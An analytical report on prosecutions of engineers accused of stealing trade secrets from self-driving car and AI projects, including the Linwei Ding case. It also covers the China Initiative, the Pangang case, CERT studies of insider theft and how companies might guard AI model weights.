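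Courts in the region disagree about how strong the evidence must be for such a severe penalty. Davila required only that intentional destruction be more likely than not, and called this a close question. AllRide proposed a milder penalty, telling jurors they could assume the lost emails were unfavourable to AllRide. Davila refused because WeRide would still have had no evidence to rebut AllRide's version of events.

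On 16 April 2020 he struck out the defences of AllRide, Wang and Huang and had default entered against them, so WeRide no longer had to prove they were liable. He also ordered them to pay the legal costs caused by their destruction of evidence. WeRide asked for more than $2 million, but the parties settled before the court decided the amount, according to Crowell & Moring's *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* (2020).

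In *Waymo v. Uber*, Judge Alsup had refused to let Levandowski's silence make up for missing proof that Uber used the files, whereas Davila allowed missing evidence to decide the whole case. The rulings are easy to reconcile, since Levandowski was using a constitutional right and AllRide was disobeying a court order. As a result of Davila's ruling, no one established whether WeRide's code was in AllRide's car.

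Prosecutors could not have won that way. Destroying evidence can be a separate crime, but to convict Huang of theft, they would still have had to prove the theft with much of the evidence gone.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018. John Demers, the head of its National Security Division, led the programme. A department fact sheet lists aims beyond trade secret theft, including finding foreign bribery cases against Chinese companies that compete with American ones and getting China to respond better to requests for legal assistance.

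The technology cases mostly involved established industries. A list by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) includes charges against the telecoms company Huawei, which prosecutors accused of offering bonuses to workers who stole confidential information from other firms. It also includes a case over General Electric's trade secrets and charges against a Taiwanese company and a Chinese state-owned one.

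Officials defended the programme by pointing to the size of the threat. The Department of Justice (2020) said about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60% of trade secret theft cases had at least some connection to China. It was still publishing both figures in November 2021. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said more than 2,000 of the bureau's investigations focused on Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, and that it opened a new case about every 12 hours. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) later quoted these remarks in its account of the threat from China.

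These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. An investigation may end without charges, so the count of 2,000 measures the FBI's workload, not the number of thefts it had found. "Some connection" to China is also a loose test that could cover both a defendant who stole for a Chinese government agency and one who had merely applied for a job at a private company there.

The critics had their own figures, from a study of cases brought under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2020. Andrew Kim, a lawyer and visiting scholar at the South Texas College of Law Houston, conducted the study, and the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, published it. MIT Technology Review reported that just under half of the defendants were accused of stealing secrets that would benefit China, a share it called far lower than the government's figures.

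The gap exists partly because the department counted cases and gave separate percentages for economic espionage and for theft, while Kim counted defendants over 24 years. Both could be right, but the 80% figure is misleading about trade secret crime as a whole because it covers only economic espionage, which by definition involves a foreign government.

Kim's more important finding was that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged under the act and significantly less likely to be convicted. The higher rate of charges does not prove bias, since nobody knows how many people in each group commit the crime. The lower conviction rate is stronger evidence of bias, because it suggests that prosecutors charged people of Chinese heritage on weaker evidence. If prosecutors required equally strong evidence against everyone, conviction rates should be roughly similar. This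 is not conclusive, because the groups may differ in other ways. For example, a defendant who has left for China, as Wang did after the FBI searched his home, may never stand trial however strong the evidence is.

In December 2021 the magazine published its own database of China Initiative cases, which remains the best-known independent count. It listed 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge of trade secret theft or economic espionage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial by then, though many cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. The low number of trade secret cases weakens the government's argument more than the conviction figure does, because stopping that kind of theft was the programme's main justification.

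Many of the remaining cases involved researchers accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions, and some of these cases failed. In July 2021 the Justice Department moved to drop charges against five researchers it had accused of concealing links to China's military. One of them, the cancer researcher Tang Juan, was due to stand trial for visa fraud the following Monday. New filings, including an FBI analysis, had raised questions that officials said they could not resolve in time, according to The Nation Thailand's *U.S. drops cases against five researchers accused of hiding ties* (2021).

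The department ended the China Initiative in February 2022 and moved its work into a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. Matthew Olsen, who had succeeded Demers, said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven the prosecutions. But he accepted that grouping cases under the name of one country had helped create the perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. His finding addressed a narrower charge than the critics were making, because prosecutors can look much harder at one group than at others without conscious prejudice.

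### What the figures show about AI cases

The AI cases are too few to show much about the China Initiative. Prosecutors charged only one of the three Apple engineers, Chen, while the programme was running. They had charged Zhang four months before it began, and they charged Wang more than a year after it ended. The programme therefore cannot explain why Zhang was prosecuted, and it was not needed for Wang's indictment. Levandowski's case fell within those years, but he was moving between two Californian companies.

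Cao had gone to a Chinese competitor and admitted copying source code at the height of the China Initiative, yet no charges became public. His case also complicates the idea that prosecutors pursued every engineer of Chinese heritage they could, though one case cannot settle the dispute over bias in either direction. It shows that court records are a poor measure of how often engineers take AI code, since an employer may sue or settle without prosecutors becoming involved.

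The prosecutors in the car cases also did not charge any company that might have received the files. They may have lacked evidence that any company did. But even when prosecutors have good evidence, a foreign company is much harder to bring to trial than an engineer in California, as the government learned in a long case about white pigment.

### Fifteen years of pursuing Pangang

Titanium dioxide makes paint, plastic and paper white. The American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest producer and would not sell or license its process to Chinese companies. Prosecutors alleged that the Pangang Group, a state-owned metals company in Sichuan, obtained the process through Walter Liew, an engineer in California who recruited DuPont employees. Liew's contracts with Pangang's companies were worth about $28 million, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

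Prosecutors had little trouble bringing Liew to trial. They indicted him in 2011, and a jury convicted him in 2014. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors charged Pangang and three of its subsidiaries in 2012, but the companies did not face a jury until July 2026.

Prosecutors first had trouble delivering the summons. A company cannot be arrested, so the court has to summon it, and the rules at the time limited how prosecutors could deliver the papers. They tried delivering them to Pan America, a New Jersey company they believed was Pangang's agent in the United States. Judge Jeffrey White ruled that this was insufficient, according to Courthouse News' *Espionage Case Falters for Bad Service of Process*. The rule changed in 2016, partly because of this case, and the government tried again. Pangang's law firm, Quinn Emanuel (2026), boasted that it had litigated over the summons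 alone for six years.

Pangang's lawyers then claimed immunity. To charge economic espionage, prosecutors had to tie the companies to the Chinese state. For the purposes of their motion, the lawyers accepted the allegation that their clients were instruments of a foreign government, and argued that such a body could not be prosecuted in an American court.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in 2021 because the two laws define a company's tie to a government differently. For economic espionage, substantial ownership or control by the government is enough. The law on foreign immunity required the government to own a majority of the company directly, and Pangang had not shown that it did. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that this immunity law does not apply to criminal prosecutions, so Pangang had to rely on older judge-made law. Judge Collins (2025), in *USA v. Pangang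 Group Company, Ltd*, rejected that argument too, because the companies had not shown that they did the work of a government agency.

The trial began on 7 July 2026 before Judge Jacqueline Corley, who years earlier had ordered Uber to hand over the Stroz report. Pangang's lawyers barely contested that Liew had stolen DuPont's secrets. As they explained to Todd (2026) in *Litigators of the Week*, they argued that Liew had repeatedly told Pangang he could legally transfer the technology, that Pangang believed him, and that he had hidden the theft. The trial was scheduled to last a month, but on 13 July prosecutors dropped all the charges with prejudice, which means they can never bring them again.

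The prosecutors gave no reason for the dismissal. The defence lawyers suggested that Corley's rulings before the trial had limited the government's evidence, that the first witnesses had gone badly for it, and that the case was old. They have an obvious interest in the first two explanations, but the third is hard to dispute. The government had also disclosed FBI interview notes very late, after saying they did not exist. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called this "a pretty significant unforced error" but warned against assuming it had caused the dismissal. Manuel Medrano, a former federal prosecutor, called the outcome "unprecedented and anomalous" in the Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026).

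Sidley expects people to see the dismissal as part of a change in the government's approach to China. Ryan saw no reason to think so, and the timing supports his view, since a department that had lost interest in such cases would more likely have dropped this one before paying for a trial.

A future case against a foreign company should move faster. Prosecutors now have a clearer way to serve a summons abroad, and the two Ninth Circuit rulings remain in force, so a state-owned company cannot count on immunity. Proving what the company knew will be as hard as before. Pangang relied on a seller's assurances, and a company that hires a competitor's engineer can similarly point to an offer letter in which the engineer promised not to bring confidential files, like the one Uber had Kshirsagar accept. Prosecutors would then need evidence that its managers knew the promise was false, and much of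 that evidence might be on servers in another country.

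## How the files were taken and how the takers were found

The five engineers accused of taking files from the Google, Apple and Tesla car projects had access through their jobs and did not need to break in. In the cases where the reason for the employer's suspicion is known, it was an uneasy supervisor, an observant co-worker, or several colleagues leaving at once. The table compares the five cases. The copying it attributes to Chen and Wang is alleged, not proved. Cao admitted copying code but denied theft. Little is public about how Tesla found out about the copying.

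| | Levandowski | Zhang | Chen (alleged) | Wang (alleged) | Cao (partly admitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of access | Senior manager who asked for a login to the design server | Core employee with broad database access | Core employee | Broad database access | Worked on Autopilot for two years |
| Type of asset | Lidar designs, test instructions, planning spreadsheet | Schematics, technical documents, some hardware | Manuals, schematics, photographs of screens | Driving source code, system designs | Driver-assistance source code |
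| Copying to departure | 47 days for the server files, 16 for the spreadsheet | 1 to 2 days before he resigned | Had not resigned | Within 2 days of his last day for four of six counts | Unclear, but before he left, according to Tesla |
| What prompted the check | Colleagues leaving for his company | Evasive answers when he resigned | A colleague saw him taking photographs | Not stated | Unclear |
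| Copying to discovery | About 10 months | Up to 4 days | Days for the last photographs, about 7 months for the earliest | 2 to 7 weeks for the April 2018 files | Unclear |
| Files recovered? | No, he never returned them | Yes, within days | Investigators found copies on his devices | FBI seized copies about 10 weeks after he left | Unclear |

A "yes" in the last row means only that someone got hold of a copy. Nobody can prove that it was the only one.

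### How well the pattern holds

Chen was one of the project's core employees, according to SiliconANGLE (2019), so Apple's access rules were no obstacle to him.

Unlike the other engineers in these cases, Levandowski had no regular need for the server he copied. An alert for large downloads would still have helped Google little, because anyone who opened the SVN repository automatically downloaded all of it. An alert for a senior manager's first visit might have worked better, though managers often have good reasons to look at their team's designs.

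The copying often happened close to a job change, but not always. Zhang's case fits this pattern best. Wang's fits less well, because prosecutors say he took the most valuable item, the full source code, 20 months before he left. Chen had applied for other jobs but had not resigned. The case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets in January 2026, fits worst. He uploaded files from May 2022 to April 2023 and resigned at least seven months after the last upload, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). If Google had checked only uploads from his last two months at the company, it would have found none of these files.

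How much an employer can do also depends on how much warning it gets. Levandowski gave no notice, and Zhang had already copied his files when he met with his supervisor. Wang gave 13 days' notice, and three of the six counts in the U.S. Department of Justice indictment are dated to the last three days of that period. If Apple had started watching his activity when he resigned, instead of looking at it in May, it might have caught him before he left the building for the last time.

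Google and Apple both had logs detailed enough to reconstruct much of what happened, but they hadn't read them in time. The delay is somewhat understandable, because a computer can easily record everything, but a person usually has to decide whether an odd entry means anything.

### What research on insider theft found

The best-known research on this kind of theft comes from CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected cases of insider crime since the early 2000s. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) covers 48 cases that led to prosecutions in the United States. A companion study of 50 cases, *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011), examines how the information left the company.

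| Finding | Share of cases | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The insider had authorised access to the information | Almost three-quarters | Moore and colleagues, 48 cases |
| The insider had already accepted another job or started a competing company | 65% | Moore and colleagues, 48 cases |
| The insider stole something within a month of leaving | 56% | Moore and colleagues, 48 cases |
| The insider began stealing more than a month before leaving | 29% | Moore and colleagues, 48 cases |
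| A non-technical employee discovered the theft | 72% | Moore and colleagues, only cases where the discoverer was known |
| There was clear information about how the insider hid the theft | 12% | Hanley and colleagues, 50 cases |

These figures match the car cases fairly well. Based on the discovery figure, colleagues who notice something strange seem at least as important as monitoring software. Chen's co-worker and Zhang's supervisor fit this finding, although the supervisor presumably had a technical job.

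Moore and colleagues divided the insiders into two types. In 27 cases, the insider acted mostly alone and took information to a new job or side business, often because he felt that work he had helped produce was partly his. In the other 21, an ambitious leader recruited others or had a larger plan, such as starting a competing company. Planning took place more than a month before departure in 71% of the cases with such a leader and 33% of the others.

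Levandowski is close to the second type, since he was building a company and recruiting colleagues for it. But there is no evidence that he recruited them to steal, and his supporters' argument that the files were his life's work is typical of the first. Chen's alleged "insurance policy" resembles the thefts by the 37% of loners who took information with no specific plan, in case they ever needed it. So an employer can't rule out theft just because an employee has no new job lined up.

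The finding that 56% stole within a month of leaving comes from only 48 cases. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 42% to 70%. The cases were not randomly sampled, and the researchers warned that their findings "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence". The CERT studies also drew on the same database, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

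Some of the findings are also dated. In the 50 cases, the most common routes were work email and removable media (30% each) and remote access (28%). Only three cases involved other file transfers, the category that would cover uploads to a personal cloud account. Personal cloud accounts feature in the cases of Levandowski, Cao and Ding. The routes change with office technology, but the link to a new job is more likely to last because the motive is obvious.

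### How far back to look

If thefts cluster before a departure, a company can save money by closely reading only the logs of people who are leaving, but it needs to know how many weeks of logs to read. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) tried to answer this in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* by measuring the time between each insider's last known theft and last day at work. CERT's database then held 93 thefts of intellectual property, but only 26 had the right sequence of events and precise enough dates.

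The researchers fitted these gaps with a geometric distribution, the pattern that results when an event has the same small chance of happening each day. Counting back from the last day at work, that chance was 2.049% a day. The share of last thefts that fall within 60 days of departure is then:

1 − (1 − 0.02049)^60 ≈ 0.71

Their own simulation gave almost exactly 70%. Three weeks of logs would cover only about a third of last thefts, and logs from more than about 130 days back would add very little.

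The 70% figure comes from a curve fitted to data on the 26 insiders, and isn't the share of them who stole in their last 60 days. The curve fits badly. On a standard statistical test, data this far from the curve would turn up less than 2% of the time if the curve were correct. The researchers acknowledged the poor fit but used the curve because they had so few cases. Their advice to look back about two months is a sensible starting point, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

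The calculation also assumes that whoever reads the logs recognises the theft. Moore and colleagues left the question of how to tell theft from ordinary work, which is probably the harder problem, for later research. Prosecutors have charged three people in total from Apple's car project. If an automatic check had wrongly flagged 1% of the 2,700 people with access to the project's databases each month, Apple would have had 27 innocent employees to investigate every month, and after a few months investigators would probably have started checking the flags less carefully.

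A 30-day review of Levandowski's activity would have missed his download from the server, which a 60-day review would have included. The shorter review would still have included the documents he exported from Google Drive in January 2016, among them the spreadsheet he later admitted stealing. Even a short review can therefore be useful without finding every file, because one suspicious export gives the company a reason to look further back.

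### Why the known cases can mislead

The table and the CERT studies include only thefts that somebody noticed, and there is no way to tell from them how many went unnoticed. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the way cases get into a sample distorts what the sample shows.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 engineers steal files, 50 in their last two months at work and 50 earlier. Their employers check only people who are leaving, so they catch 30 of the first group and 5 of the second. Of the 35 known thefts, 86% took place shortly before a departure, compared with 50% of all the thefts. Some of the clustering in the real cases may also come from checking mainly people who are leaving.

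This problem is especially severe in the 2013 study, which included only insiders who stole before they left and whose thefts were discovered afterwards. It would have excluded someone like Chen, who came under suspicion while still employed.

Other cases are discovered but never reach court. Hanley and colleagues cite a survey in which organisations reported handling 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. That figure includes fraud and sabotage as well as theft, and covers only incidents the organisations knew about. CERT's theft studies were limited to cases that reached the courts. The 48-case study also required a prosecution, so it would have excluded a dispute like Tesla's with Cao.

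The discovery times in the table, which run from a few days to ten months, are therefore not typical of insider theft. They cover only people whom someone eventually suspected and leave out thefts that nobody discovered. Foley & Lardner's argument that Wang's case shows the value of log reviews has the same weakness, because a company cannot tell from one success how many thefts such reviews missed.

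The bias can also make monitoring look worse than it is. If a company's software blocks a suspicious transfer and a manager settles the matter in private, there is no court record. Public cases therefore over-represent serious or embarrassing incidents.

The Levandowski case alone is enough to show that a download of 14,000 files can go unnoticed for ten months at one of the world's most capable technology companies. But nobody can calculate from known cases like his how often this happens. To find out how well its own monitoring works, a company would have to run tests, for example by having authorised staff copy harmless marked files and counting how many of the copies its security team notices.

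### From design files to model weights

Any lesson from the car cases for protecting model weights has to come from comparison, and file size is the easiest thing to compare. The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights, also called parameters, times the bytes used to store each one.

| Data | Calculation | Size | Compared with Google's 9.7 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 1.5 billion parameters × 4 bytes | 6 GB | 0.6 times |
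| Files Levandowski downloaded from the server | | 9.7 GB | 1 |
| Main folder on the laptop Zhang handed over | | About 40 GB | 4 times |
| Very large language model | 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes | 2,000 GB (2 TB) | About 200 times |

A small model would have fitted inside the 9.7 GB download that Google overlooked, but a 2 TB model would have been much harder to miss. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 9.7 GB takes less than a minute and a half to transfer, while 2 TB takes about four and a half hours. A simple defence for a large model is to limit how much data can leave the servers that hold its weights. With a total limit of 100 GB a day, copying out all 2 TB would take 20 days, which gives the security team time to notice. That limit would not have protected Google's lidar designs, which were small enough to download within a single day's allowance.

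But large file size is a weak defence on its own, because a portable drive can hold 2 TB. A limit on network traffic therefore has to come with control over who can plug devices into the servers. The limit also doesn't protect source code or notes on training methods, which are much smaller.

The larger difference is what the taker can do with the files. A lidar schematic is a set of instructions for engineers, who have to understand it, order the parts, have boards made, align the lasers, and find out why the first version doesn't work. Uber had Levandowski, one of the leading people in the field, but it was still developing its lidar in May 2017, 17 months after his download.

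Running a model from its weights takes much less skill, but getting enough computing power is an obstacle for the largest models. Just holding 2 TB of weights takes 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each. That rules out most individuals, but not a company or government that already runs a data centre.

Design files are worth more than weights in one respect, because weights reveal little about how to build the next model. Google's planning spreadsheet, which listed solved problems, was closer to the knowledge a competitor needs to keep improving. A rival that stole only weights would have a copy that slowly went out of date. Source code of the kind Wang allegedly took falls in between, because a rival can run it and also learn from it.

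This difference changes which defences make sense. The CERT approach of checking people when they leave assumes, as Moore and colleagues state openly, that most of the harm comes after the departure. That was reasonable for lidar designs. After a ten-month delay, a court could still usefully order Uber to help recover the files and keep Levandowski away from its lidar work, because Uber had no finished product and needed his expertise. If he had taken the weights of a language model, neither order would have achieved much, because the buyer could have been running the model without him for most of that time and could have made any number of copies.

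So for weights, the company has to stop the copying or notice it within hours. It can keep the weights away from most of its staff, which Google and Apple couldn't really do with their design files because whole teams of hardware engineers needed them open to do their jobs. Most people who work with a language model need only its answers, so they can send it questions while the weights stay on a server they can't copy from. Some researchers need to work on the weights directly, but they can often do so on the company's own machines.

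There are also fewer false alarms when few people can copy the file. If 20 people have that permission instead of 2,700, a check that wrongly flags 1% of them a month produces one false alarm every five months, and someone can look into each one properly. A company could also require a second person to approve any transfer. Hanley and colleagues suggested that organisations needing the highest security ban removable media or allow it only in special cases that they audit carefully. Such a rule would have been a nuisance on a car project with thousands of engineers, but it is only a small inconvenience when it covers a handful of servers that hold a model's weights.

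## The Linwei Ding case and later claims of theft from AI companies

Linwei Ding took documents about the supercomputers on which Google trains its AI models, so his case is more closely related to AI than the earlier ones over lidar designs and a car's circuit boards. Like the car engineers, he had access through his job and was planning to work elsewhere. But he spread his copying over almost a year and disguised it, and Google took about 19 months to find it. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of trade secret theft and economic espionage, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions.

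### What he took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets into seven categories:

- Three cover Google's own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). They include its internal specifications, the machines that house it, and the software that divides work among many chips.
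- Two cover the machines and software that Google built around the GPUs it buys from another company.
- Two cover a network card, the SmartNIC, that moves data quickly between machines.

Google intended some of these chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and reduce its dependence on the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

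All of these categories cover AI infrastructure and consist mostly of specifications and design documents. None lists model weights or training data. A rival would still have had to get chips made or buy GPUs, and write the software, much as a rival with Google's lidar schematics would have had to build the sensor. The GPU documents were probably the most useful to Ding in the short term, because his start-up proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that prosecutors told the jury the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process".

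Accounts of the case give very different figures for how much Ding took. He transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of them were trade secrets. Levandowski pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide which documents were trade secrets in his case. Ding's jurors had to mark the ones they thought qualified on the verdict form, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

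### Nineteen months unnoticed

Ding copied text from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. It probably worked because the PDFs were new files that Google's systems could not recognise as confidential.

The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. They averaged fewer than four documents a day, so an alert for unusually large transfers would have been little use.

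Google had more monitoring than the car projects are known to have had. It logged uploads to outside storage, and its software checked for employees who logged in from one location just after using their badge at another. It also restricted network access for employees travelling in China. None of these measures exposed Ding's uploads while they were happening.

On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He then signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the non-public Google information he held. He did not mention the thousand or so files in his first account.

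Google seems to have taken no further action for three weeks. On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing in November as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It cut off his access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his office on three days in December when Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

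According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after signing the statement. A search of his history on 8 December would probably have uncovered the first account in time to prevent the download.

Even a review limited to Ding's last 60 days at Google would have included the upload on 2 December, which was reason enough to look further back. But Google, like Apple in Zhang's case, made a full check only when it learned about his next job.

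### His ties to Chinese companies

The first company was Rongshu, a Beijing startup that planned to develop software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. In June 2022, less than a month after Ding's first upload, its chief executive emailed him about an offer to become chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu.

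By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, without telling Google. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups, and in November he granted one of its affiliates 7% of Zhisuan in return for investment. That month he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to Bloomberg Government, he also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could do so.

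The Wire China reported that prosecutors had no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone. The crime of theft does not require anyone to use the secrets or pass them on. His lawyers said that he had made personal notes to help him remember his work, and that planning a company before leaving an employer was common in Silicon Valley. The first claim is hard to reconcile with 14,000 pages and a false statement to Google's investigator. The second is fair, but founders do not usually need their employer's chip specifications to plan a company.

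### Why the theft verdicts survived

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the San Francisco federal court expressed doubts about the espionage charges in April 2025, saying he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved a different country, according to one of the reports listed in Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Critics of the China Initiative had made the same complaint about other cases. Chhabria nevertheless let the charges go to trial. Ding had argued that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets, but Chhabria held that the statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, Courthouse News reported.

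At trial, Ding's lawyers relied heavily on criticism of Google's security. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. Prosecutors had alleged in the indictment that only staff who needed the secrets for their work could access them. If the defence figure is right, Google guarded some of these documents far less closely than Apple guarded its car project, which only about 5,000 people were allowed to know about.

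The jury rejected this argument after about three hours of deliberation, though it was a serious one. The law requires reasonable measures, not the best available ones, and everyone at Google had signed a confidentiality agreement. On 29 June 2026, Chhabria refused to overturn the theft verdicts. He cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

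### Why the espionage verdicts did not

The trouble with the espionage counts was timing. Prosecutors based the theft on uploads that ended in spring 2023, but their evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind came from the autumn and winter:

| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Ding circulated a presentation for investors that cited Chinese government policies on AI |
| December 2023 | He applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that his product would help China match international computing power |
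| 14 December 2023 | A Zhisuan memo named government agencies and universities as potential customers |

At a hearing after the trial, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from Ding's actions in September or October that he already intended to benefit the Chinese government in April.

Prosecutors first replied that Ding could have planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022, when he began uploading. This is possible, but they had little evidence for it. Their better argument was that the same crime included his download to his own computer in December 2023, when he was plainly courting the government. Chhabria replied that the theft was already complete in April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury the December download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said they could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

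On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give the government the secrets. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had, at most, "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

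He also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of intent. A well-organised thief who had arranged a state customer beforehand would leave better evidence of espionage than an engineer who looks for buyers afterwards.

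Prosecutors could still bring similar charges after this ruling. If they had presented the December download to the jury as a separate theft, they would have had evidence of Ding's plans from the same weeks. They might still have lost, since Chhabria doubted that wanting the government as a customer was enough. But a state body that buys a copy of Google's system benefits from it, and another judge might let a jury decide.

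Many early accounts of the case are now wrong because Ding was later acquitted of economic espionage. An FBI assistant director called it the first conviction on AI-related economic spying charges, according to The Washington Times (2026). *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, described the case as a possible model for future ones. It also noted that such prosecutions often fail over intent to benefit Beijing, which is why the espionage charges against Ding failed. In October 2026, two months after the acquittal, China Money Network still described him as convicted of economic espionage. His remaining convictions are for theft of trade secrets, the crime that Levandowski and Zhang admitted.

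### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. One report probably added or dropped a zero, and the judgment in case 3:24-cr-00141 would show the correct amount.

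The odd length of the prison term may have to do with immigration. Ding is a Chinese citizen, and US immigration law treats a theft offence with a term of at least a year as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very hard to avoid. Chhabria is unlikely to have chosen the length to shorten Ding's time in prison, because federal prisoners earn time off for good behaviour only on terms of more than a year, so a year and a day would usually mean an earlier release.

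Ding was appealing his conviction when the State Department sanctioned his business network on 19 October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover Zhisuan but not Rongshu. They also cover MiraclePlus's investment company, two of its funds, and a firm that one of the funds owns. The sanctions prohibit Americans from investing in these businesses or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

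The government used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law covering foreign people and companies that take part in, support or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The espionage acquittal didn't prevent this, because the law doesn't require a benefit to a foreign government. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) accordingly described the theft as apparently benefiting Chinese firms.

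Sanctions also let the government act against a foreign company without summoning it to court, a step that took years in the Pangang case. The drawback is that the government has not had to prove to a jury what MiraclePlus knew. Prosecutors showed that MiraclePlus invested in Ding's company, but they had no evidence that he sent his investors any Google documents.

### Five outcomes compared

| | Maximum prison term | Sentence | Time served |
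|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski | 10 years on the count he admitted | 18 months, $95,000 fine, about $756,000 in restitution | None, because of the pardon |
| Zhang | 10 years | 120 days, no fine, about $147,000 in restitution | Not confirmed; he had to report to prison by 19 June 2024 |
| Chen | 10 years if convicted | None; he pleaded not guilty and the case was still pending in early 2024 | None reported |
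| Wang | 60 years if convicted on all six counts | None; he left for China before prosecutors charged him | None |
| Ding | 70 years on the seven theft counts; 175 before the partial acquittal | One year less a day, $2,500 or $25,000 fine, about $189,000 in restitution | Unclear; he is appealing |

The maximum terms are almost useless for predicting sentences. Ding's sentence is about one seventieth of the maximum he faced. The maximums for each count are added together, and prosecutors decide how many counts to charge for one course of conduct.

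The difference in estimated loss probably explains part of the gap between Levandowski's and Ding's sentences, because the sentencing guidelines base the recommended term largely on loss. The basis for Ding's sentence is less clear, however. Levandowski accepted a loss of up to $1.5 million. With the same loss and no discount for pleading guilty, Ding's recommended range would have started at 33 months, so Chhabria must have settled on a lower loss, made other reductions or gone well below the range. The acquittal probably helped Ding too, because the guidelines recommend more time for a thief who intends to benefit a foreign government.

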